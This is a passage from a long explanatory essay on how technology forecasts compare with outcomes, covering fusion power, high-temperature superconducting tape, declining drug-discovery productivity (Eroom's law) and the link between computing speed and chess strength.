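Wurzel and Hsu give energy gain the same weight as cost and public acceptance, and warn that the approaches with the best triple products may not become the first commercial ones. The triple product does not measure several of the remaining problems.

A fusion power plant also needs a supply of tritium, which the triple product does not measure. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, so almost none occurs naturally. A plant that supplied a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 170 kilograms a year, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. The plant must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the blanket can lose almost none of them. To offset losses, designers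 add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release a second neutron when a fast one hits them. Nobody has yet run a complete breeding blanket around a fusing plasma.

The neutrons that make the fuel also damage the reactor's inner wall. They knock atoms out of place and leave helium inside the metal, which makes it swell and turn brittle. Tests in fission reactors reproduce this damage only in part, because neutrons there carry much less energy than fusion's 14.1 MeV. Operators would have to replace the wall every few years, using remote control because it becomes radioactive, and the plant would earn nothing during the replacement.

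Power plants also have to run for months. JET's largest release, in 2023, was 69 megajoules, or about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, over a few seconds. Most tokamaks drive the current in their plasma the way a transformer does, which works only in pulses. The French tokamak WEST did hold a plasma for 22 minutes in 2025, though without tritium. A laser plant would have to fire about ten times a second. In the two and a half years to May 2025, NIF managed eight shots with a gain above 1. High yields also damage its optics. Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the laboratory has capped the laser at 1.9 megajoules while it repairs the worst-affected beamlines.

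A fusion plant also has to produce electricity cheaply enough to sell. Solar power will probably keep getting cheaper while engineers work on fusion, which would lower the price a fusion plant must beat. Fusion could still earn more per unit of electricity by producing at night, but batteries are competing for those hours too.

### The case for stronger magnets

Optimists have a good answer to the problem of size, which is to use stronger magnets. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* notes that the pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and that fusion power rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows about 16 times the power from the same volume. A newer type of superconducting tape makes such fields practical.

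SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, depends on these magnets. Its plasma should be four times as dense as ITER's at the same temperature, so it needs only about a fifth of the confinement time to reach nearly the same triple product, in about a fortieth of the volume. A smaller machine costs less, and investors can pay for it without a treaty between governments. It is also faster to build, so engineers could correct mistakes in the next machine after a few years instead of a few decades.

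The idea has some experimental support. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces it to C-Mod, a small MIT tokamak with very strong magnets, which set a record for plasma pressure in 2016. But C-Mod's triple product was less than a tenth of TFTR's because its small plasma lost its heat in a twentieth of a second. SPARC's projected 0.77 seconds comes from models fitted to earlier machines, and nobody has run a tokamak under its conditions. Strong magnets also leave the problems of breeding tritium and toughening steel unsolved. They may make the wall problem worse, since a compact plant sends its neutrons through a smaller area than a larger plant with the same output.

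Past failures are not decisive evidence against fusion. In a letter in Physics Today, a physicist with 60 years in the field recalls that engineers once joked that electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use, would always be 30 years away.

### The leading projects in late 2026

ITER's crew installed the seventh of the reactor's nine main modules on 25 and 26 November and expects to install the last two by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth went in almost six months ahead of schedule, though ITER adopted that schedule in 2024 after earlier delays.

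If funded, NIF's planned upgrade would raise its laser energy to 2.6 megajoules and its yield above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12, starting in 2032. Pacific Fusion, a private company, broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico in August and signed a cooperation agreement with the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026).

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded private fusion company, raised $1 billion this summer, after raising $863 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). The target date for SPARC, its tokamak, is 2027. Shankland (2026) makes the company's case that SPARC will be the second machine to pass breakeven, after NIF, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. If SPARC meets its projections, the tokamak record will rise eightfold after 32 years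 without progress.

Sceptics doubt that power plants will follow soon. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that recent breakthroughs point to commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years, and Manheimer expects every one of the start-ups to fail. SPARC cannot settle that argument, because it will neither breed tritium nor generate electricity. The company leaves both to ARC, its planned power plant. Proctor's *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (2026) reports that the company published five peer-reviewed physics papers for ARC in June.

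## High-temperature superconductors: critical temperature and usable wire

Commonwealth Fusion Systems winds the magnets for its SPARC fusion reactor from tape coated with a superconducting ceramic, one of a family that physicists discovered in 1986. Politicians and the press soon expected these ceramics to transform power lines, trains and computers. They based this largely on one number, the critical temperature below which the materials superconduct. It had just risen above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, the threshold that mattered most to engineers.

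### Three limits

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled with liquid helium. Every superconductor has three limits:

- the critical temperature, above which its resistance returns;
- the critical field, the strongest magnetic field in which it still superconducts, measured in teslas (the strongest permanent magnets produce about 1 tesla);
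- the critical current, the most it can carry without resistance, which engineers usually quote per square centimetre of cross-section.

A superconductor's limits on temperature, magnetic field and current depend on each other. In *Understanding Superconductivity*, published in Invention & Technology, the physicist McKelvey explains that a magnetic field lowers the critical temperature and that every current creates a field. The critical current therefore shrinks as the material warms and reaches zero at the critical temperature. A useful wire has to run well below that temperature, so McKelvey estimated that a practical room-temperature superconductor would need a critical temperature of about 400 K, or 127°C.

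Critical temperature became the headline number because of the cost of cooling. Liquid helium boils at about 4 K and is scarce and expensive. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, and Time's May 1987 cover story, *Superconductors!*, noted that it cost less than milk. That month *Superconductivity*, a briefing paper for President Reagan's economic advisers, put the cost of reaching the new materials' temperatures at 5% of the earlier cost. Nitrogen's boiling point was therefore the obvious threshold.

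### What the trend predicted in 1985

The record critical temperature rose slowly, from 4.2 K in 1911 to 9.2 K in 1930 and 23.2 K in 1973, and was still 23.2 K in 1985. A straight line from 1911 to 1973 climbs 0.31 K a year and reaches 77 K around 2150. The dating formula, which assumes constant percentage growth, gives 2017. A forecaster in 1985 who included the twelve flat years would have got about 2195 from the straight line and 2037 from the formula. Using only the data since 1973, the forecaster would have got no date, because the record had not risen.

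Specialists were no more hopeful. In the 1970s McKelvey asked Bernd Matthias, who had helped discover the best superconductors of the time, when the record might pass 77 K. Matthias thought they were unlikely to see even 40 K in their lifetimes.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory found superconductivity at about 35 K in a copper oxide ceramic, a class of material that usually insulates. Early in 1987 the groups of Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu reached 93 K with yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO). This passed the threshold 30 to 50 years earlier than the exponential trend implied. That trend was based on metals and their alloys, so it could not predict when someone would try a different class of material.

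### The forecasts of 1987

Some people immediately extrapolated the new trend. Arno Penzias, head of research at Bell Labs, told Time that critical temperatures had risen fourfold in a year, and that another such rise would bring room-temperature superconductors "in less than a year". With g = 4, the dating formula does give ten months for the rise from 93 K to 300 K, but the prediction was based on a single year of growth. By 1990 the highest reproducible critical temperature was 125 K.

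Time predicted cables that would carry a city's electricity without loss, levitating trains, smaller computers and more powerful motors. In July 1987, President Reagan told a conference that the breakthroughs had brought the country to "the threshold of a new age" (Reagan Library, 1987).

The more careful forecasts gave later dates. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published the most detailed ones in 1990. Its *Applications of Superconductivity* forecasts 5 to 10 years for defence and electronics, 10 to 15 for medicine and industry, and more than 15 for power and transport.

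| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductors (Penzias) | 1987 | 1988 | 125 K by 1990 |
| Wire or coils usable "with complete confidence" (Osamu Horigami, Toshiba) | 1987 | about 1992 | tape on sale by 2011, in limited lengths and at a high price |
| A 100-ton ship driven by magnets, helped by the new materials (Yoshiro Saji) | 1987 | 1991 | a Japanese ship sailed in 1992, with the old helium-cooled magnets |
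| Full potential (White House briefing paper) | 1987 | 2007 or later | not yet reached |
| Large-scale uses, "if feasible at all" (OTA) | 1990 | about 2010 | strong magnets in the 2020s, but little use in power grids |

In a 1988–89 OTA survey, American firms expected to sell their first product in 1992 on average and Japanese firms expected to in 2000, although the Japanese firms were spending about 50% more.

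Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise* looks back at a crowded physics meeting of March 1987 and says that no one realised how long it would take. That is slightly overstated, because the White House paper said two months after the meeting that it might take 20 years or more.

### What the ceramics lacked

The obstacles were known in 1987. Time reported that the new ceramics carried only about a hundredth of the current of conventional superconductors. Walter Robb of General Electric said that fixing this would take a second invention, and he gave even odds that anyone would ever make it.

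The first problem was brittleness. Metal can be drawn into wire and wound into a coil, but a ceramic cracks like a dinner plate.

The second obstacle was the boundaries between crystals. A ceramic normally forms as many small crystals, or grains, pointing in different directions. Current crosses from grain to grain fairly easily in the older superconductors, but in the copper oxides it falls roughly tenfold for every ten degrees of misalignment between neighbouring grains. The electrons that carry the current travel in pairs, and in these materials each pair extends over only a nanometre or two, so even a thin layer of disorder at a boundary impedes the current.

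The third was the movement of magnetic flux. A strong magnetic field enters these materials as many thin tubes, and a current flowing past them pushes the tubes sideways. Their movement takes energy from the current, so resistance returns even below the critical temperature. Small defects in the crystal can pin the tubes, but at 77 K heat shakes many of them loose.

Chu recalls that early YBCO carried only 10 amperes per square centimetre and failed in a field of 0.01 tesla, about that of a fridge magnet. According to OTA, a superconducting generator would need about 100,000 amperes per square centimetre in a field of 5 tesla. YBCO had passed its temperature threshold by 16 K, but its current density was about 10,000 times too low for a generator.

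### Growing the ceramic on metal tape

The first wires companies developed were silver tubes packed with powder of a related ceramic, BSCCO. The silver alone made them expensive. Coated tape later solved much of the problem by using very little ceramic. Manufacturers cover a strip of strong nickel alloy, thinner than a human hair, with buffer layers whose crystals all line up. They then grow a film of superconductor one or two thousandths of a millimetre thick, which copies the alignment, and finish with silver and copper. The film is thin enough to bend with the metal.

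The superconductor in the tape is usually REBCO, which is YBCO or a similar compound with another rare-earth element in place of yttrium. *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (2023) says that two advances made REBCO suitable for strong magnets, the tough alloy strip and the defects that manufacturers build into the film to pin the flux.

By the 1990s Chu could report a current density of a million amperes per square centimetre at 77 K, but producing such material by the kilometre took much longer. *Status of high temperature superconductor based magnets and the conductors they depend upon* (2011), published 24 years after the critical-temperature record passed 77 K, describes REBCO tape as a commercial product that was still expensive and limited in length.

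Tape still has weaknesses. In *Observation of REBCO delamination in the resistive insulation nested coils*, Lu, Dixon and colleagues (2025) tested a coil for a planned 40-tesla magnet in Florida. Two of its modules lost superconductivity at a current well below the design value. The team took the modules apart and found stretches of tape that carried very little current. In the one stretch they examined closely, the layers had peeled apart.

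### The price of carrying current

Buyers compare superconductors by price per kiloampere-metre, the cost of enough wire to carry 1,000 amperes over one metre. Around 2000, Grant and Sheahen's *Cost Projections for High Temperature Superconductors* gave the usual estimate that wire must cost about $10 per kiloampere-metre at 77 K to compete in power equipment. The paper correctly predicted that prices would stay well above this "for some time to come".

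*Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets* (2022) gives prices per kiloampere-metre at 4.2 K and 6 tesla of about $80 for coated tape, $1.70 for niobium-titanium (the standard superconducting metal) and $8 for niobium-tin. *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (2025) gives $150 to $200 for tape. The higher figure does not mean that tape became more expensive, because the price per kiloampere-metre depends on the operating conditions. It doubles, for example, if a stronger field halves the current a tape can carry.

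The 2025 paper also estimates that tape costs 100 to 200 times as much as its raw materials, so manufacturing could become much cheaper. But greater production does not guarantee lower costs. The paper notes that the superconducting wire for ITER cost about as much per kilogram as it had in the late 1980s, when development began.

### Where the tape is used

The clearest successes are very strong magnets. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida uses REBCO in a 32-tesla research magnet, and the company Bruker uses it in a 28.2-tesla instrument for studying molecules. These magnets run in liquid helium, the coolant that the new materials were supposed to make unnecessary. At 4 K the tape carries large currents in fields where the older superconductors would stop working.

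OTA partly anticipated this in 1990, when it wrote that people had perhaps overemphasised operation at 77 K and pointed to opportunities at 20 to 30 K. Yet the 2011 paper forecast that most of the eventual demand would come from energy systems running near 77 K in weak fields. The high critical temperature did matter, since materials that superconduct at higher temperatures tend to tolerate stronger fields when cold, but 77 K was the wrong threshold for the tape's most successful use.

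Fusion magnets now drive much of the demand for superconducting tape. The British company Tokamak Energy says that the UK's planned prototype fusion plant will need about 30,000 kilometres of it. Seibo's *Compact fusion boom propels PLD REBCO tape production* (2025) reports that the leading manufacturers using pulsed laser deposition (PLD) each make more than 3,000 kilometres a year. A Shanghai factory whose building was finished in October will eventually make 15,000 kilometres a year, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Finishes Second-Gen, High-Temperature Superconducting Tape Base Building* (2026). If fusion keeps pushing production up and prices down, tape may become cheap enough for utilities.

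High-temperature superconductors have been slower to reach particle accelerators. In 1990, OTA cited an estimate that demonstrating an accelerator dipole magnet, which bends the beam, would take at least 12 years. AZoM's *Berkeley Lab Scientists Develop First 6 Tesla High-Temperature Superconducting Dipole Magnet* (2026) appeared this December, 36 years later.

### What became of the power lines, trains and computers

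Superconducting power lines were the best match for nitrogen cooling, because keeping a long cable full of liquid helium is very expensive. OTA reported estimates that a helium-cooled line would be economical only above 5,000 megavolt-amperes (a measure of power capacity), while a nitrogen-cooled one might be economical at 500. Most utilities wanted lines of 200 to 1,000, so for once, crossing 77 K brought a product within the range its customers wanted. But electricity demand had slowed, and utilities were building few lines of any kind.

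The benefit was also smaller than claimed. The White House paper said that resistance wasted 15 to 20% of the electricity sent over long distances, but OTA put the average loss on a transmission line at about 4%.

Demand may now be coming from data centres. The American company VEIR began with transmission lines and has switched to nitrogen-cooled cables for data centres (Pierpoint, 2026, *Solving the AI data center power bottleneck with superconductors*). It has raised $110 million to replace copper there (Jendrischik, 2026, *Veir bringt Supraleiterkabel in KI-Rechenzentren*).

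Land and track account for most of the cost of levitating trains, so the superconductor was never the main obstacle. OTA concluded that even a room-temperature superconductor would not much improve the trains' prospects in the United States. In computing, high-temperature superconductors had to compete with silicon chips that kept improving. IBM dropped a computer project based on older superconductors in 1983 because it expected ordinary chips to catch up before the machine was ready.

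### Higher temperatures under pressure

The record critical temperature has since risen much further, but only under enormous pressure. In 2015 physicists in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 K in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur at about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. By 2019 two groups had found it at 250 to 260 K, about the temperature of a household freezer, in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen at somewhat higher pressures. The samples are specks held between the tips of two diamonds. These hydrides superconduct at close to room temperature, but nobody can make wire from them because they stop superconducting without the pressure.

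### A better guide than the thermometer

Forecasters in 1987 could have learned more from the older superconductors than from the record of critical temperatures. Niobium-tin has a higher critical temperature than niobium-titanium, carries more current, and stays superconducting in stronger magnetic fields. But engineers made most of their magnets from niobium-titanium, because it bends and niobium-tin is brittle. Even niobium-titanium took about ten years to become a sophisticated cable, although researchers had got good performance from it within a year of its discovery.

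OTA drew on this history when it guessed that large-scale uses were 20 years away. Its estimate was still somewhat optimistic, but far better than any based on the temperature curve. Current per square centimetre and price per kiloampere-metre would have been better metrics, since they measure what a wire buyer needs. Even these might not have given a date in 1987, because the improvement depended on someone finding a way to line up the crystals along kilometres of metal. Robb's even odds were probably a fair summary of what anyone knew.

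## Drug discovery: faster laboratory tools, fewer drugs per dollar

For sixty years, nearly every laboratory metric in drug discovery improved while the industry produced steadily fewer new drugs per dollar. The mismatch was broader than with high-temperature superconductors, where one well-known metric improved and the useful product came decades late.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They measured how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. From 1950 to 2010 that number halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes exponential improvement. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug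 discovery*, a 2023 review, gives round figures of about ten drugs per billion dollars in the 1970s and less than one by 2000.

The number of drugs approved per dollar fell over this period entirely because spending grew about a hundredfold while approvals stayed much the same. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 drugs the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had been essentially constant, whatever they did to raise it.

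### What got cheaper

Scannell and colleagues listed the tools that had improved meanwhile, and Scannell and Bosley repeat the list in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). A chemist's yearly output of drug-like molecules rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure took at most a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years before.

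Gene sequencing improved most. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost at the centres it funds since 2001, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, print the series. It falls into three parts:

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
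| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 2.8 years |

The steep fall in cost began when the centres switched to a new generation of machines in January 2008. Even this series would have been hard to extrapolate. In October 2007, the dating formula would have given 2028 as the date of the $1,000 genome, based on the growth rate of the previous six years. In October 2011, based on the rate since 2007, it would have given the end of 2012. The cost first dropped below $1,000 in November 2019.

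The series also leaves out the analysis that matters most to a drug company. According to NHGRI, it covers the cost of labour, chemicals, machines and basic data processing, but not of assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from other people's, or interpreting the differences.

### What people expected in 2000

When scientists announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said that it would revolutionise the treatment of most human diseases, but he didn't say when. In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick wrote in JAMA that gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure, Alzheimer's disease and many other conditions would probably be available by 2020. The same year the Boston Consulting Group's *A Revolution in R&D* estimated that genomics could cut about $300 million and two years from the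 development of a drug, which then cost $880 million on average.

On the Eroom's law trend, the cost of developing a drug more than doubled over the following decade. By 2010 it had reached $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures, according to the 2012 paper cited in Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The geneticists' predictions were somewhat more accurate than the consultants'. A class of cholesterol drugs that reached the market in 2015 came directly from the study of families with unusual genes, but there was no large increase in new drugs for common diseases.

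A forecaster in 2000 could have used fifty years of data on output, which showed drugs per dollar falling, instead of guessing from the tools. Nature had published a paper on what was slowing drug innovation as early as 1980. Extrapolating drugs per dollar would have predicted a fall of a little over half by 2010, which is about what happened. The optimists extrapolated the trend in research inputs and assumed that output would follow.

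### Four explanations

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Lubroth and Scannell revisit in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Scannell thinks a good explanation has to identify a problem that is large enough to outweigh the better tools and that gets worse every year.

The first cause is the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would sell badly if every Beatles record were free and people never tired of them, and new drugs face roughly that kind of competition from old ones. When a patent expires, other companies sell copies (generics), often at about a tenth of the price, and the drug works as well as ever. Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports that generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and fill over 90% today. Each success therefore makes its own field less attractive and pushes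 research towards diseases that have resisted it. This problem clearly grows as successes accumulate. Solar panels have no equivalent problem, because last year's panels are not available for free to compete with this year's.

The second cause is stricter regulation. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Regulators added requirements after each later scandal and rarely removed them. Scannell would now rename this cause, since regulators mostly reflect what the public wants. Doctors in the 1950s tried drugs on patients in ways that may have been very productive but that nobody wants to bring back.

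The third factor is spending habits. Research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so companies responded to most problems by adding people and money. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, but are now less than its research spending. Eroom's law measures drugs per research dollar, so any spending that produces no extra drugs makes the decline look steeper. Some of the decline may have happened simply because companies could afford to be wasteful.

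The last cause is overconfidence in brute force, the belief that testing more compounds against more molecular targets must produce more medicines. The share of drugs that got through human trials did not rise as the tools spread, and Scannell and Bosley write that drugs are more likely to fail in trials today than in the 1970s. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, attributes about 75% of the cost of drug development to failures and finds that only about one in ten drugs entering trials wins approval.

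### How a slightly worse test cancels a much faster one

Scannell and Bosley modeled how a company chooses compounds to explain how a faster test could do harm. That harm isn't obvious, so brute force looks at first like a minor contributing cause.

In a simple model, each candidate compound has two scores. R is how well it would do in patients, which nobody knows yet, and Y is how well it does in a laboratory test, for example on cells or mice. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, runs from 0 (the test is useless) to 1 (the test ranks compounds in exactly the order of their performance in patients). Scannell and Bosley call this correlation the test's predictive validity.

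The company keeps the compounds whose Y is above some cut-off y. If it keeps only the best one in a thousand, it has to test a thousand for each one it keeps, so a stricter cut-off and a faster laboratory amount to the same thing in the model. A compound truly works if its R is above a second cut-off, r. The chance that a compound the company keeps is a good one is then

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

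Suppose that one compound in a hundred would work. The formula gives these chances:

| Correlation with patients (ρ) | Best 1 in 1,000 kept | Best 1 in 10,000 kept | Best 1 in 100,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |

A company that tests ten times as many compounds, but with a test whose correlation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, goes from 23% to 21%. If it tests a hundred times as many at 0.3, it falls to 15%. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug research would regard a tenfold gain in speed as large and a change of 0.1 in the correlation as negligible, if they could measure it at all. Speed also helps less when the test is poor. The hundredfold increase adds 23 percentage points in the top row but only 7 in the bottom one.

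Real projects pass compounds through several tests in a row, so Scannell and Bosley modeled that too, assuming that one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the best tenth. A company would screen ten candidates per good drug with a perfect test, 14 with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. With four tests at 0.9, it would screen 22, and 91% of the compounds that passed all four would be good. With four tests at 0.3, it would screen about 739, and barely half of those that passed would be good.

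Adding a test can even make the choice worse when its results closely match those of an earlier test but are a poor guide to results in patients. A company may therefore learn very little from two mouse experiments that give the same result.

### Why good tests run out

The model shows what effect a small loss of validity would have, but not that one occurred. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that validity fell because the best laboratory models go out of use. A laboratory model that predicts well soon leads to drugs that work, as animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure did. Those drugs become cheap generics, research on the disease stops being profitable, and companies stop using the model. Models that predict poorly stay in use because they don't lead to cures. The remaining models are therefore those for diseases such as advanced cancers and Alzheimer's, and average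 quality falls. Stroke is a notorious example of a disease with poor models. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a 2023 review, reports no evidence that animal results in stroke have carried over to patients, despite massive investment.

Older methods also fit the idea. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist James Black's team, looking for drugs against stomach acid, tested some compounds in live animals and measured acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but the team learned a great deal from it. Later companies often began by finding the compound that bound most tightly to a single protein, and discovered its other faults too late to fix them.

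The hypothesis is hard to test. Measuring how well a model's results correlate with results in patients would require giving people many compounds that had failed in the laboratory, so every estimate is an educated guess, as Scannell and Bosley concede. The rising failure rate isn't conclusive evidence either, because failures also rise when new drugs have to beat a higher standard (a higher r in the formula), even if the tests haven't changed. The Beatles problem and falling validity would therefore have similar visible effects, and both are probably contributing.

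It is also a retrodiction, published in 2016 after the decline it explains had ended. But it does identify validity as the number for a forecaster to ask about. Validity was harder to measure and report to managers than throughput.

### The trend stopped when people named it

The blog Soft Machines extended Eroom's law to the year 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the whole world produces. The author meant this as a joke about extrapolation. In a 2020 *Journal Club* piece on *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a paper published that year by Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, Pande, Richardson and Conde point out that the 2012 paper used data up to 2010, about when the trend broke. Had the law continued, drugs per billion dollars would by 2026 be at less than a third of their 2010 level. Scannell told Lubroth that the figure has instead "bumped around flat". Yearly approvals have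 roughly doubled from their pre-2010 range of 20 to 30, so spending must have roughly doubled too.

The usual explanation is genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can pick the right target, build a laboratory model that shares the fault, and find the patients who have it. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, sequencing raised ρ, but mainly for rare diseases and certain cancers. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 study of more than 50,000 research projects from 1990 to 2017, found that failure rates had fallen at every stage of human trials and that successful projects increasingly targeted small groups of patients. The genome enthusiasts of 2000 were partly right, but the gains came about ten years later than they expected and for a narrower set of diseases.

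The recovery is smaller than the count of approvals suggests, because each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Financial measures look worse still. Deloitte's *Unlocking R&D productivity* (2018) estimated that large companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.9% in 2018, while the cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion to $2.17 billion. Deloitte's sample probably exaggerates the decline because, as Scannell warns, companies attract analysts' attention after a lucky run and then drift back to the average. Even so, Scannell thinks the industry's overall returns in recent years were probably below its cost of capital, apart from a recent lift from the new weight-loss drugs.

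### Drugs designed with AI

AI is the latest tool that people expect to multiply the number of new medicines. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide early in 2027. People dispute whether it counts, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must be involved for a drug to be called AI-discovered.

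Trial results so far are mixed. One AI candidate was dropped after Phase 1, which tests safety in 20 to 100 people, and another failed in Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, has had better results. AI helped choose both its target and its molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

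Jayatunga and colleagues counted results across companies in 2024. AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1 in 80 to 90% of cases, compared with the tracker's usual rate of about 70%. Only ten had reached Phase 2, where about 40% passed, compared with a usual 33%. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern fits what the decision model predicts if AI has improved the chemistry more than the choice of what to treat and how, because a well-made molecule is safer but still fails if the biological idea behind it is wrong.

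Scannell worries that AI trained on poor biological models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Choosing which biological model to trust also takes research judgement, where AI systems are still weak. The optimistic case rests on the top row of the table above, where speed helps a lot because the test is good. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start from data on human patients and use AI to get more out of it.

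*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes the present correctly, but the lack of approvals is weak evidence about the future. Human trials alone can take most of a decade, so the drugs now nearing a decision come from the AI of several years ago. Scannell compares the situation to American factories that replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. They gained little until owners rebuilt them around small motors, 20 or 30 years later. The Phase 2 pass rate will probably change years before the number of approvals does.

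## Chess and Go: computing speed and playing strength

Faster computers played better chess, whereas faster tools did not give the drug industry more drugs. The relationship in chess was so regular that engineers could plot a machine's strength against its speed and estimate how fast one would have to be to beat the world champion. Nobody could make such an estimate for Go, an ancient Chinese board game, and many experts expected computers to take much longer to beat the best players than they did.

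### Searching ahead

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. A single move by one side is called a ply. When the program runs out of time, it scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, which adds up points for the pieces and their placement. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

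In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explain how the work of searching grows with depth. A typical position allows about 38 moves, so each extra ply would multiply the work by 38 if the machine searched every line. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, cuts the factor to about six. Searching D plies therefore means examining roughly 6^D positions, and a machine must be about six times faster to search one ply further in the same time.

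Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points in a match. A lead of 200 points gives about three quarters. An average tournament player is rated around 1500, a master 2200 and a grandmaster 2500. Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985, was the first to pass 2800.

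### Two early misses

In a 1957 speech published the next year, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their reasoning, which rested on recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", though they gave no measure of that speed. Their best evidence about chess was that several computers knew "the rudiments" of the game.

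The next well-known forecast came in August 1968, when the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In December 1989 Levy lost all four games of a match against the machine Deep Thought.

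### Thompson's experiments with Belle

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories. In the late 1970s, Thompson had Belle play twenty-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and 170 in the second, though an estimate from twenty games can easily be off by 100 points.

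A second experiment matched every search depth from four to nine plies against every other. Ratings still rose with depth, but more slowly above about 2000 points. Even so, people adopted a rule of thumb that doubling a machine's speed adds about 100 points. Thompson (2005), in *Thompson, Ken oral history*, recalled some "really fake-y" calculations from the early 1980s, which suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

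Anyone could work out a date from this threshold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation from the number of moves a champion has to look ahead and the growing speed of special-purpose computers. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recalls that the answer was 1998, but the chronology from his 1990 book, as Kurzweil Technologies reproduces it, gives 2000.

### From speed to depth to rating to date

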